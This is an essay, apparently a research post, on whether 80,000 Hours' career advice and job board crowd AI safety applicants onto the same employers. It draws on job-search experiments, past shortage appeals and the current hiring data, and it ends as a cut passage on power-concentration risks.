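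The *AIS Hiring Snapshot* gives some support to both explanations. Apollo Research had 12 openings in its own hiring system and 11 on the 80,000 Hours board, a close match even if the counts come from different weeks. But Goodfire, which had the most openings in the snapshot, doesn't appear in the board's organisations view, and neither does Eleos AI. The staff may list individual jobs at both, but readers who browse by organisation won't find either.

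A fair comparison is harder to find for the AI companies. Epoch AI's *AI lab job postings* found that sales and related work made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, and nobody expects an AI safety board to include those roles. The board lists too few of the companies' jobs relative to everything they advertise. It might list too many relative to their safety jobs alone, but checking this would require deciding which jobs count as safety jobs.

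A blind review could test whether 80,000 Hours' job board favours some employers. Reviewers would read a sample of vacancies from many employers' hiring systems, with the employers' names hidden, and pick out those that met 80,000 Hours' published criteria. If Anthropic had 10% of the jobs they picked and 10% of the board's listings, the board would be reflecting the market. If it had 20% of the listings, the board's staff would be favouring it, perhaps only because they know it well.

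This would settle the question for listings but not for applications. Employers may already have the data on applications, because the board's application links can include a label showing where the visitor came from. A group of employers could pool their figures and calculate one Herfindahl index for applications that came through the board and another for the rest. The shortage of employers couldn't explain a difference between the two, since both would cover the same vacancies. But differences between the applicants might, because people who use the board may already prefer certain employers.

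80,000 Hours could test whether its highlighted tag concentrates applications by showing the tag on a job to a random half of visitors. If the people who saw it applied to that employer more often and to others less often, the tag would be concentrating applications. 80,000 Hours could also hide the OpenAI listings from a random half of visitors and later ask both groups where they had applied. If both groups applied to OpenAI equally often, removing the company from the board would do little to change where readers apply.

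## Does giving many job seekers the same advice crowd them?

Economists have run large experiments of this kind on ordinary job seekers. The one most relevant to career advice took place in Denmark. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, 2022) gave similar advice to most of the unemployed in some areas and to few or none in others, so they could see whether advice that helped a few people still helped when most of their competitors had it too.

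### What a simple trial misses

Suppose 100 people in a town are competing for 40 jobs. An adviser helps a random 50 of them, and 25 of those find work, compared with 15 of the other 50. A simple trial would put the benefit at 20 percentage points. But without the adviser, 40 people would still have found work, about 20 from each group, so the help only shifted about five jobs from one group to the other, which economists call displacement.

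A trial that only compares job seekers who get advice with those who don't can't detect displacement, because displacement affects both groups. Researchers therefore randomise twice. They first randomly choose what share of job seekers in each town will get advice, including none in some towns, and then randomly choose which individuals get it. If people without advice do worse in towns where many others got it than in towns where nobody did, the advice has displaced them. If people with advice do worse where many others also got it, they are crowding each other.

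Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues used this design in a 2013 study, *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* Altmann and colleagues list it among several studies in which traditional help for some job seekers harmed others who received none. A column published by the World Economic Forum (2016) groups the study with other trials of intensive counselling. It reports that these trials found positive effects, but that the benefits may not outweigh the considerable cost. The case for such programmes is weaker still if some of the benefits came at other job seekers' expense.

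### The Danish trial

The Danish trial covered all 92,098 people in the country who were receiving unemployment benefit on 17 March 2019. They had to log in to the public job site at least once a week, and had already listed there the occupations they were looking for work in. One group saw the number of vacancies in those occupations within 50 kilometres. A second saw up to three alternatives to one of those occupations, chosen from the ones that unemployed people who used to work in it had most often moved into. A third saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the site.

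In ten of Denmark's 98 municipalities, every job seeker was in the control group. The advice went to 60% of job seekers in 44 municipalities and to 90% in the other 44. Since people also look for work in neighbouring municipalities, Altmann and colleagues calculated the share of job seekers who received the advice across each person's municipality and those bordering it.

Across the whole country, the advice seemed to have little effect. People who saw vacancy numbers earned about 2% more over the following year than the control group, and the other two groups did not earn significantly more. The results are very different when areas are grouped by the share of people who got advice. The table shows the difference in earnings from the control group, partly calculated from the published estimates.

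| Local job seekers with advice | Saw vacancy numbers | Saw other occupations | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | +8.5% | +8.7% | +7.8% |
| 50–75% | +2.1% | +0.8% | 0.0% |
| Over 75% | −0.5% | −1.4% | −0.6% |

The advice raised earnings by about 8–9% when few other job seekers had it, but had no benefit when more than three-quarters did. This is probably because people with similar targets received similar advice and applied for the same kinds of job. Where advice was rare, those who had it applied to occupations with fewer applicants per vacancy than the control group did, but they lost this advantage as the advice spread.

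People without advice did not lose out when more of the others had it. Their earnings rose by about 0.5% for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people with advice, although this could be chance (p = 0.08). If the rise was real, it may be because some of their competitors had gone elsewhere.

These estimates also give a rough idea of how widely to spread the advice. If T is the share of job seekers who see other occupations, and the effects change in a straight line as T rises, the average gain per job seeker in Danish kroner is

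26,327 × T − 26,198 × T²

The average gain in earnings is highest when about half of job seekers have the advice, at roughly 6,600 kroner, or 4.5% of average yearly earnings. When everyone has it, the average gain is almost zero, though not negative. Leaving out the uncertain benefit to people without advice lowers the peak to about 4,600 kroner, but the peak still occurs when about half of job seekers have the advice.

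The decline is better established than the size of the initial gain. The suggestions raised the share of applications going to the suggested occupations only from 26.5% to about 27.1%. Even if the site didn't record every application, a 9% rise in earnings, or nearly that, is surprising from such a small change. The estimate also depends on a small part of the country. Only 10,746 of the job seekers lived in areas where no more than half had advice, and any of them who had advice must have lived next to a municipality where nobody did. But Altmann and colleagues found no significant link between the share of job seekers with advice in an area and the earnings of people who had been unemployed there a year earlier, so existing differences between areas probably don't explain the result.

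### Suggesting other occupations and employers

The Danish suggestions were modelled on a much smaller experiment reported in *Providing Advice to Job Seekers at Low Cost* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2016). Belot and colleagues invited 300 job seekers to search for real jobs in a computer room once a week for twelve weeks. After three weeks, half of them began to see jobs in other occupations that might suit them, based on labour market data. This group considered a wider range of jobs and got significantly more interviews. The effects were strongest for people who had been searching narrowly and had been unemployed for a few months.

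The same three economists later tested automatic suggestions on long-term unemployed people in Britain. *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* reports positive effects on finding a stable job and on reaching a set level of earnings, which were significant among people who used the site at least once. But the original experiment gave new suggestions to 150 people, too few to crowd a labour market. It is most comparable to the top row of the Danish table and doesn't show what would happen if everyone used the same tool.

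*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) describes a French experiment with job recommendations designed to prevent crowding. The researchers worked with a public website that predicts which firms will hire, whether or not they have advertised. Their model recommended firms with better hiring prospects to more people, allowed for the difficulty of changing occupation, and assumed that a firm's hiring would not rise in proportion to the applications it received. They emailed personal recommendations, drawn from about 39,000 firms, to 533,557 job seekers and compared them with 266,740 who got no email.

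Few people acted on the emails. In a survey, recipients said they had applied to about 7% of the firms recommended to them, and the researchers estimate that they would have applied to about 6% without the emails. Over four months, the emails had no significant effect on the share of people who found work. The share who found a short-term contract rose by 0.14 percentage points from about 15%, which could be chance (p = 0.09). *Encouraging and Directing Job Search*, an earlier paper on the experiment, emphasised a 2% increase in job finding among women, but in the later paper Behaghel and colleagues found only limited evidence that the effect was larger for women.

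The recommendations themselves were good. About one application in 143 to a recommended firm led to a job, compared with an estimated one in 386 if people had applied across all the firms on the site.

To test for crowding, Behaghel and colleagues randomly chose some firms to recommend to about 41 people each and others to recommend to about 85. Applications succeeded 0.77% of the time at the firms with fewer recommendations and 0.66% at the others (p = 0.09). Crowding would lower the success rate, but so few people followed the recommendations that the second group of firms received only about 4% more applications. Even if every firm had hired a fixed number of people, the success rate should have fallen by about 4%, not 13%, so chance probably accounts for much of the difference. The researchers also looked for displacement across whole areas, as Crépon and colleagues had, but their estimates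 were too imprecise to be useful. A public service can evidently send half a million people to different employers, but how much crowding this prevents is still unclear.

### Showing people the competition

Another approach is to tell people how many others have applied and let them decide. Gee (2017), in *The More You Know*, analysed a 16-day experiment on LinkedIn in March 2012 with 2.3 million people. When people opened a job posting, a random quarter of them saw how many others had started or finished an application. This made them 3.5% more likely to finish an application.

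Gee did not find that the effect grew or shrank with the number of applicants. It should have grown if people took a large number as a sign of a good job, and shrunk if they wanted to avoid competition. Some of the results fit a simpler explanation, that people feel more comfortable applying when they know more about a job, whatever the number is.

Three experiments on Facebook's job board in 2019, with millions of users, produced a different result (Bhole, Fradkin and Horton, 2021, *Information About Vacancy Competition Redirects Job Search*). Some users saw labels on jobs in the search results, such as "21 - 50 applications" or, for jobs with fewer than five, an invitation to be among the first to apply. The labels increased applications to jobs with fewer than five applicants by 3.8%. Applications fell for jobs with more than 20, though the fall was statistically significant only for those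 with 51 to 200. Total applications rose by just 0.6%.

The difference is most likely due to when people saw the number. On Facebook, they saw it while comparing jobs, before opening any of them, so a low number could lead them to choose one job over another. On LinkedIn, they saw it after opening a job, so it could only affect whether they applied. Bhole and colleagues favour this explanation, which fits their finding that, among people who opened a posting on Facebook, the labels raised applications by about as much as on LinkedIn.

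The users also differed. Facebook's board mainly listed jobs that don't require a degree, while nearly all the LinkedIn users who gave their education had one. AI safety applicants have more in common with the LinkedIn group, so they might not avoid competition the way Facebook's users did. But *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search* (Fradkin, Bhole and Horton, 2026) added a survey experiment and concluded that job seekers generally prefer to avoid competition and don't treat a job's popularity as a sign of quality.

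The labels did redirect applicants, but only slightly. A job that would have attracted four early applicants would gain an average of 0.15 more, or about one extra applicant for every seven such jobs. Bhole and colleagues could not measure whether the labels improved matches across the whole market, because users who saw the labels were competing with users who didn't.

### Other ways to publish career advice

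80,000 Hours could change how it presents problems and jobs without changing its opinion of them. For example, it could put the top problems in an unordered group, as it used to do with its second tier. Readers would no longer pick a problem because it came first, but the Danish trial suggests that this would not be enough to prevent crowding in a large audience. Job seekers in the trial saw several unranked alternatives, and the benefit still disappeared when most people had similar lists. An unordered group also hides differences that matter. If the next person would add 12 units of good on one problem, 10 on another and 2 on a third, readers who spread evenly would add an average of about 8 each at first, while the first few to follow a ranking would add 12 each.

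Estimates of how many more people a field or employer can absorb would address crowding more directly. Such estimates could have helped job seekers in France, where applications to firms with above-median predicted hiring succeeded 3.4 times as often as applications to other firms, yet people were only slightly more likely to apply to them. Denmark's vacancy numbers were a simple estimate of capacity that counted openings but not the people competing for them, and they too stopped helping once most people could see them. A career-advice page could give both the openings and the competition, for instance "room for about 40 more people this year, with 25 already in training".

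The main difficulty would be collecting the figures. The French service had hiring records for every firm in the country, but AI safety has no such records, and its employers' hiring plans depend on grants. An honest estimate might be "between 20 and 80", which is harder to act on than a ranking. Readers could also mistake a small capacity for a low priority.

Applicant counts are easier to produce, but the two website experiments suggest that where they appear matters. Counts on the page for a single job may bring in more applications, even to employers that already have too many, while counts in a list may send some people to less popular jobs. In a selective field, the count can also mislead. A qualified person has a better chance at a job with 300 applicants, ten of them qualified, than at one with 30 applicants, 20 of them qualified. Employers willing to share the figure could instead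 publish how many people passed the first stage of their last hiring round.

Expiry dates would help readers recognise old advice. On Facebook, users who couldn't see how long a job had been open sent 1.8% fewer applications, and applications became more concentrated on the same jobs. Job boards usually show dates already. If an article says a field is short of researchers, the staff could also set a date by which they will recheck the claim or withdraw it. Checking takes time, and a claim that expires in six months is of limited use to someone considering a four-year doctorate. Dates may also draw readers to the staff's latest announcements.

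Recommendations could also differ between readers. Altmann and colleagues propose giving each kind of advice mainly to the people it helps most. In areas where few people received advice, suggesting other occupations increased working hours about four times as much for people whose target occupations had few vacancies per job seeker as for those with better prospects. A careers adviser could similarly suggest alternatives to people aiming for the most crowded roles and encourage the rest to carry on. Advisers can easily do this in private calls, but they can't do it on a public page because every reader sees the same advice.

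### The objection to hidden steering

Automatic recommendations could spread people out on a larger scale, but readers may not know this is happening. Suppose Employer A would suit Ruth best, but a website shows her Employer B because it has already sent forty people to A. If the page describes B as her best match, it misleads her, because she would reasonably assume the recommendation depended only on her own skills and interests.

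The French emails had a mild form of this problem. They told recipients that the firms might be interested in their profile, but didn't mention that the model also spread job seekers out to avoid sending too many to the same place. The harm was probably small, since the recommended firms were still much better prospects than the average firm on the site, and anyone could search for others. The problem would be more serious for an adviser whose readers rely on it to make career decisions. Readers who later discovered the practice might also stop trusting its other advice.

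The page could tell readers "We show different employers to different readers because some already have enough applicants", and link to the complete list. Some readers would then apply to A anyway, so the advice would spread people out less effectively. This effect might be smaller in AI safety than in an ordinary job market. A Danish job seeker mainly wants a job, but many people entering AI safety want the field as a whole to succeed, and for them a full applicant pool at A is a good reason to try B. Choosing B could still mean lower pay or a move to another city, so the final choice should be theirs.

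### What carries over to AI safety

The general pattern in Denmark probably applies to AI safety, but the share at which the benefit disappeared does not. Danish job seekers were spread across a whole economy, and the advice they received depended on their target occupations. Readers of 80,000 Hours all see the same ranking and compete in a much smaller field, so crowding could start when far fewer than half of them follow it. But general articles may influence people less than personal suggestions on a site they have to visit every week. In a trial mentioned in the World Economic Forum column, a general brochure for job seekers had no effect overall, though it had some effect on those at risk of long-term unemployment.

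If the Danish pattern holds, advice that sends many people toward the same jobs will mostly harm others who follow it. Someone who has never heard of 80,000 Hours might even face less competition for the jobs it doesn't mention. Personal coaching could have a different effect, because an adviser who helps someone write a better application for a job they already wanted may only be helping them beat another candidate. That is closer to the displacement that Crépon and colleagues studied.

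The Danish trial would be hard to repeat in AI safety because people apply across borders and there are no separate local markets to compare. The French method of varying recommendations by employer would be more practical. 80,000 Hours could feature a random half of its smaller employers for three months, then ask all the smaller employers, featured or not, how many applicants they had and how many were good enough to interview.

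The Danish and French researchers measured whether people found work and, in Denmark, how much they earned, but not how good they were at their jobs. That omission matters in AI safety, where a better researcher may be worth much more than an adequate one, so an employer can gain from having many more applicants than posts. The gain shrinks quickly as applicants are added. If ability follows a bell curve and an employer always hires the best applicant, the recruit will average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with 10 applicants, 2.5 with 100 and 2.7 with 200. Moving a random 100 applicants from an employer that has 200 to one that has 10 would lower the standard of the first employer's recruit by about 0.2 standard deviations and raise the second's by about 1.0. The case for spreading applicants is stronger still because employers can't always identify the best person and reading 200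 applications takes time.

Scarce supervision limits what any of these formats can achieve. Ordinary firms may create some extra jobs when many good applicants appear, but an AI safety group with nobody free to supervise newcomers can't. If 300 people apply for 50 supervised places, 250 will miss out however evenly they spread their applications. Better information could fill places that would otherwise stay empty and match people to places better. To increase the number of places, advisers would have to reach a different audience, such as experienced research managers who could supervise others soon after joining.

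## Does advice adjust before a shortage becomes a surplus?

An appeal for experienced supervisors would have precedents. In 2018, 80,000 Hours called for more people in operations. About two years later its staff told readers that the need had eased, and after funding grew in 2021 and 2022 they again said more people were needed. An earlier and broader message, that effective altruism had "talent gaps", went uncorrected for about three years. Enough time has gone by since both messages to check whether people kept arriving after the need had passed, as they would in a cobweb cycle.

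### The operations shortage

Operations staff handle hiring, pay, offices and events so that their colleagues can concentrate on research or other work. 80,000 Hours' *Operations management in high-impact organisations* reports a 2017 survey in which leaders of effective altruism organisations named operations among the roles they most needed, behind general research and management. Across all kinds of role, the median leader valued a recent junior recruit at $250,000 in donations over three years, and a senior one at $1 million. When 80,000 Hours staff then asked one manager about operations alone, the manager valued a good junior recruit at $300,000 and a good senior one at $5 million.

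The advice then changed several times:

- In March 2018, Benjamin Todd and Roman Duda published the first version of this article. The EA Forum lists it under its original title, *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*.
- In June, the podcast episode 80,000 Hours' *The audacity to fix things without asking permission can change the world* already included a discussion of what the article had got wrong. An episode about ending the bottleneck followed in July.
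- In November, in 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, the staff still listed operations among the main needs of AI work. But they had noticed that some posts, once hard to fill, now attracted more good applicants than employers could tell apart.
- In 2020, they edited the article lightly and added a note that the need was "somewhat less" than before. Several recent hiring rounds had succeeded, fewer posts were open, and competition for them had grown.
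- By January 2022, they had dropped operations from their list of priority career paths.
- The current version of the article no longer has the 2020 note. It says that the growth in funding in 2021 and 2022 means organisations need more operations staff.

Readers waited about two years for a clear statement that the shortage had eased. A capable person can move into the role within months, so several groups of readers could have acted on the appeal before the staff changed it.

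In the 2020 note, the staff credited the article and "other efforts" with making people in the community more interested in operations. They also said that employers seemed to find it easier to hire from outside the community. The article had argued that hiring outsiders usually didn't work out, so part of the easing of the shortage may have come from employers doing what it advised against. The removal of operations from the priority list is weaker evidence of a response to a surplus, because a member of staff explained that the list already included working at effective altruism organisations in general, which covered operations.

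### Employers who disagreed

In January 2022, an anonymous policy worker asked on the EA Forum whether the note was wrong. Senior people at three or more organisations had given the worker the impression that the operations shortage was worse than ever. The people who replied reported very different experiences.

One person had hired operations staff both during and after the appeal and had never noticed a shortage. A job advertised in about 2018 had attracted 50 or more applications worth reading, and similar jobs now attracted more than 100. The number of highly skilled candidates in each hiring round had risen from two or three to about ten, though the rounds were at different organisations. But someone who worked on hiring at Coefficient Giving could easily think of more than ten organisations or projects that were struggling to find operations staff.

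Location probably explains some of this. The first employer hired remote workers, while many of the others wanted people in the San Francisco Bay Area. The word "operations" also covers very different jobs. A former operations worker at the Center for Human-Compatible AI rated the need for several of them from 0 (too many people) to 10 (a dire shortage). Junior project managers got 5, chief operating officers got 7, and personal assistants and chiefs of staff got 9. If those ratings were right, the 2018 appeal may have produced enough junior staff while the shortage of senior staff continued.

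Pay was another reason for the disagreement. The employer who had seen no shortage pointed out that office-based operations jobs paid little for cities as expensive as San Francisco and London. Staff at 80,000 Hours agreed that salaries should rise, but noted that universities set them at some research institutes. In their example, an organisation that gives ten equally paid staff a 10% raise to attract an eleventh spends about twice the old salary to add that person. An employer that can't or won't pay this may go on reporting a shortage, and any appeal for applicants then has to attract people whom the salary does not.

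More funding brought the shortage back. In a cobweb cycle, the 2020 note would have put people off and so helped cause the next shortage. One mid-career reader with an operations background did say the note had been disappointing, which is a little evidence of this. But organisations were growing quickly and would have needed more staff anyway, much as the oil crash would have happened without the extra petroleum engineers. The advice was late to follow this second swing. The note was still in place in January 2022, when a member of staff said they would consider updating it.

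### A cancelled training camp

Training programmes can add to the delay, because organisers need time to raise money and find students. EA Norway, an effective altruism organisation, began looking into the operations shortage in autumn 2018, after the appeal by 80,000 Hours, and planned a camp to recruit and prepare operations staff. In January 2019, 80,000 Hours and several employers confirmed that hiring was still difficult, and in March the EA Meta Fund gave the project a grant.

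The organisers then asked operations staff about all their difficulties, not just hiring. They listed twelve difficulties from nine interviews, and 18 people voted on which were most pressing. Keeping written records of procedures and retaining staff came out well ahead, and hiring was not in the top five. In September 2019, Chung, Evjen and Ljønes announced in *An update on Operations Camp 2019* that they would not run the camp. They thought other problems were more urgent, but did not think hiring had become much less important.

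The group of eighteen was small, and staff who spend their days looking for missing documents may notice that problem more than a shortage of colleagues. When the organisers held another session in London that October, people mentioned hiring among their priorities. Still, a few months of questions stopped the camp from training people for a market that had fewer openings by 2020. The grant gave Evjen and Ljønes time to compare hiring with other needs, which they later wrote they had not done before applying.

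### "Talent gaps"

80,000 Hours began promoting the idea of talent gaps in 2015, after a real change in demand. Large funders had started to enter its top problem areas in 2014, and organisations could suddenly pay for more jobs than they could fill with people who had the right skills.

The staff sometimes used a precise definition, under which an organisation is talent-constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning money to donate. This describes a person who can already get the job and doesn't specify how many people can. Readers could easily take it to mean that any able person would find work.

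*The career and the community* (March 2019) calls "talent-constrained" a "very misleading phrase" that left talented people, especially recent graduates, without jobs and disillusioned with the movement. An anonymous applicant described such an experience in *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (February 2019). The applicant had ranked 16th of about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. In twelve months they applied for 20 positions, abandoned three of the applications and got no offer from the other 17. They estimated that this took about 300 hours.

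Six of those 17 applications were for operations jobs, such as chief of staff or academic project manager, and the applicant reached the last stage in four of them. At the time, 80,000 Hours was calling operations one of the biggest bottlenecks. This is only one person's experience, but an employer desperate for staff would probably have hired someone who came so close. Another applicant replied describing more success, including an offer from the Future of Humanity Institute, after spending at least 220 hours on changing careers in 2018. That person could spend so much time on it only because they had savings and parents who could help.

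By then, 80,000 Hours had already published its November 2018 clarification, which admitted that the confusion was "partly our fault" and recommended naming particular skills instead of talking about talent. The more specific the need, the harder it is to fill, so a talent gap can be a sign that most people won't be able to help. The staff also estimated that a typical hiring process accepts 1–10% of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire as usual would still accept only 3–30%. They suggested that organisations publish these ratios, but a commenter objected that acceptance rates are a poor measure of how skilled recruits have to be, since Walmart's rate in Washington was about 2.6%.

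The clarification was good, but it came three years after the message, when most of the applicant's year had already passed. The staff had also noticed a harder problem, which is that employers usually describe what they need over the next year or so, while someone choosing what to study may need to know what employers will want in five to twenty years.

It is uncertain how far the message caused the crowd of applicants. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* includes a list of errors from the organisation's December 2019 review, in which staff said they had been "overly credulous about how easy it is to cause career changes" and regretted not making it clearer that good jobs existed outside effective altruism organisations. The second mistake could have concentrated applicants on a few employers even if the message brought nobody new into the movement. The argument about shortages continued in March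 2020, when *A naive analysis on if EA is talent constrained* collected information about individual organisations and a reply from 80,000 Hours maintained that certain skill bottlenecks were still very pressing.

### Junior researchers in 2026

Junior technical research is the clearest candidate for a surplus today. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical fellowships in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also leave places unfilled. Governance fellowships add perhaps several hundred graduates a year.

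A programme's acceptance rate can understate people's chances of getting in somewhere, because one person can apply to several programmes. If everyone applied to five programmes that each accepted 3% of applicants, and nobody took more than one place, 15% would get in. The number of graduates overstates how many people have been trained, because some people complete more than one fellowship.

Whether there are too many graduates depends on the size of the field. If openings again equal 35% of existing posts, the roughly 1,100 posts in the independent count would produce about 385 openings a year, one for every five or six graduates. A field of nearly 10,000, the widest estimate, would produce about 3,500, more than the number of graduates. These figures suggest a surplus for the research nonprofits that most fellows have heard of, but don't show whether there is one across AI companies, universities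 and governments.

MATS reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. This is encouraging, but fewer fellows were looking for work then, and MATS is better known than most programmes.

The job listings look less hopeful for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) sorts its 69 openings from 17 June by seniority. It counts a job as clearly open to people early in their careers if the title included a word such as "junior" or "fellow", or if the description asked for no more than two years' experience. Only 6% of the openings, or about four jobs, met that definition, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Most of the others didn't indicate a level, so some may have been open to beginners. Only 11 jobs stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four.

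Advice alone is unlikely to have caused this, since funders paid for the fellowships and AI was constantly in the news. 80,000 Hours still ranks technical research second among career paths, so it has responded to the new shortages mostly by adding other roles to its recommendations.

### The shortage of supervisors

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. The interviewees described many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Employers therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust. But some large organisations had spare supervisors and no permission to add posts. The interviews produced impressions rather than counts.

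An invented example shows how slowly supervision can grow. Suppose a field starts with 250 supervisors, each of whom can take on two newcomers a year, and a third of those newcomers can supervise others three years later. Suppose also that nobody leaves and there is money for everyone. The table shows how many newcomers the field can take each year, and how many it could take if 50 more experienced supervisors joined at the start.

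| Year | 250 supervisors at the start | 300 supervisors at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 600 |
| 2 | 500 | 600 |
| 3 | 500 | 600 |
| 4 | 833 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,167 | 1,400 |
| 6 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 7 | 2,056 | 2,467 |

If 2,000 people finished fellowships every year, the first field would not have room for a full year's graduates until the seventh year. By the end of the sixth year, 7,000 graduates would have missed out on a place. Each of the 50 extra supervisors would make room for 20 more newcomers over those six years, 12 directly and 8 through people they had trained. An experienced person may therefore add much more to the field's capacity to take in newcomers than you would expect from their own research.

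Demand may also change while people train. The employers MATS interviewed mostly wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly on established lines of work. But most of the technical organisations expected people who could start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior staff for routine technical work within two to five years.

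Such forecasts could also be wrong. A commenter asked how well a similar MATS report from 2024 had held up. The reply was that MATS had not formally checked, but that the report's broad categories still seemed right and the emphasis was shifting. Checking old forecasts would take little effort and would help show how far ahead employers can predict their needs.

### Training aimed at researchers

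The programmes that produce so many junior researchers train few people to run organisations. In 2025, one former fellow counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who did not want to do research. None of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. The former fellow argued that people who might be outstanding at advocacy or management often have to prove their research ability first, and that employers then treat a research fellowship as a sign of commitment even when hiring a manager.

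An experienced hiring manager replied that this preference could be sensible. He would choose a researcher who had become a manager over a business graduate with a career in technology, because he could teach a researcher to manage people adequately but could not teach the business graduate enough about the research to set priorities well. If many employers agree, research fellowships are a reasonable route into some management jobs. They are a poor route into finance, events or communications, where technical knowledge matters less.

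*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also describes a shortage of generalists, people who run operations or programmes, or who recruit and train others. Vacancies for these roles often attract hundreds of applicants, but by informal accounts almost none meet the employers' expectations. Employers can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field. They want programme managers and heads of operations to have both experience and a good knowledge of AI safety, but mostly find people with only one of the two. The supply of money also depends on scarce staff, because only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide.

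### Short of people or short of posts

In a February 2026 EA Forum discussion, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, someone asked why candidates with elite credentials struggle to find work if the world's most pressing problems need more people. Conor Barnes replied that applicants often lack the specific skills or field knowledge a job requires, and that a problem can need more people while the organisations working on it lack the management capacity to take them on.

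The questioner was not satisfied, and argued that an employer who can insist on a perfect fit from 300 good applicants doesn't seem to face a shortage. Technology companies, the questioner said, had hired and trained people quickly during the pandemic because they needed them. The questioner also asked why more money was not going into management and training if managers were now the limit. That question is fair, but the comparison with technology companies is less persuasive, since many of them laid off thousands of people soon afterwards.

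Another commenter compared 80,000 Hours to a restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The tacos may be as good as promised, but people who crossed town for nothing will not come back. The commenter was fine with the restaurant advertising, but wanted it to say how many tacos it had.

Barnes's distinction is correct, and it explains how a problem can rank as neglected while employers turn hundreds of people away. Its neglectedness score doesn't fall when people apply for jobs they can't get. Some of them can still help by working elsewhere, and Barnes pointed out that many useful jobs are outside effective altruism organisations. But a reader who sees that a problem needs people will naturally expect someone to hire them.

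### The new appeal for senior staff

80,000 Hours has begun to recommend jobs that could increase organisations' capacity. Its 2026 career review, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, recommends becoming a chief operating officer, chief of staff, recruiting lead or programme manager. In separate surveys by 80,000 Hours and a grantmaker, organisations said that senior management and operations posts were the hardest to fill. Some donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risks in the coming years, and one nonprofit plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year.

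People called most of these jobs scarce in January 2022, and management ranked above operations in the 2017 survey. This looks more like one long shortage of senior staff than a cycle, and the shortage seems to have eased in 2020 mostly for junior posts. If so, the new appeal is late but unlikely to produce a surplus of experienced managers soon.

The new review is also more careful than the 2018 appeal, which said that someone smart and hardworking with the right mindset could usually learn what they needed fairly quickly. The review describes a strong candidate as someone who has, for instance, run operations while an organisation grew from 30 people to more than 100. It warns that employers often reject experienced applicants early for not knowing enough about AI safety.

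Many experienced people have already responded. In interviews published in 2026, 18 professionals described trying to move into AI safety, and several had left secure, well-paid jobs to do it. One interviewee went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. One organisation received 670 applications for one special-projects job. Some employers found candidates with impressive CVs disappointing in practice, but another regularly had at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed ready for the next stage. Employers may struggle to recognise the managers they need as well as to find them, and more applicants would make recognising them harder.

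The operations episode is most likely to repeat among juniors. On the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours encouraged them to be optimistic about this path too, because many organisations promote their own early-career staff instead of hiring managers from outside, and directed them to the old operations article as a place to start. But only people who already have a first job can be promoted. New programmes for generalists, such as the Generator Residency, will help some juniors. If the programmes grow faster than the number of first jobs, generalists could end up where junior researchers are now.

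The number of managers the field needs is also small compared with the audience for the appeal. Suppose 50 organisations each grew from 40 staff to 80, and one in every eight recruits had to be a manager. They would create 2,000 posts, more than the independent count of the whole field in 2025, but only 250 would be for managers. If one in every 2,240 subscribers to the 80,000 Hours newsletter were suitable, they could fill all the management posts.

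## Does listing new problems spread people out or start new crowds?

A large audience matters even more when only a few dozen people work on a problem. 80,000 Hours has recently promoted two problems that small, extreme power concentration and the moral status of digital minds. These listings spread people out if they draw readers who would otherwise have gone into alignment, but they start new crowds if they draw more readers than the few people already there can supervise.

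### From totalitarianism to power concentration

Extreme power concentration is the possibility that advanced AI will let a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Rulers and chief executives have always needed soldiers, officials and employees, who can refuse orders, but AI systems doing the same work might not refuse. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes several ways this could happen, which might reinforce each other. Someone could take over a government using military AI that is secretly loyal to them. A company could become so rich that the government no longer depended on ordinary taxpayers. Powerful people could also use AI to stop others from understanding what was happening and organising against it.

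80,000 Hours used to cover AI-enabled power grabs under "risks of stable totalitarianism", one of its emerging challenges. In April 2025 it published a short profile on the topic, *AI-enabled power grabs*, based largely on *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the same month. Two months later, its staff put the new entry near the top of the list. 80,000 Hours said it wanted to focus on the scenarios it thought most likely to be severe and urgent, some of which would not be totalitarian in the traditional sense.

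The short profile was about people deliberately seizing power. Rose Hadshar, one of the paper's three authors, wrote a much longer replacement that also covered economic forces and the loss of public understanding. 80,000 Hours published it in December (Hadshar, 2025) and now calls the entry "extreme power concentration". The new name is less confrontational, and Hadshar recommends such language in the profile because talk of "power grabs" could provoke the people it is meant to restrain.

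Hadshar knew of a few dozen people working on the problem at a handful of organisations, and even fewer working on it full-time. As of September 2025, the only public grant round Hadshar knew of was a $4 million programme, though more money was available privately. The programme was probably *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. It offered up to $4 million, reviewed applications in July and October 2024, and funded 13 projects.

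Some of those projects would be hard to classify. One pays journalists to investigate AI companies' lobbying, and another pays legal researchers to study how competition authorities should weigh national security. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many people in government, law, universities and civil society work on power concentration more generally. The figure of a few dozen includes only people focused on the extreme, AI-driven kind. The problem would look far less neglected under a broader definition.

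### A high rank without a general invitation

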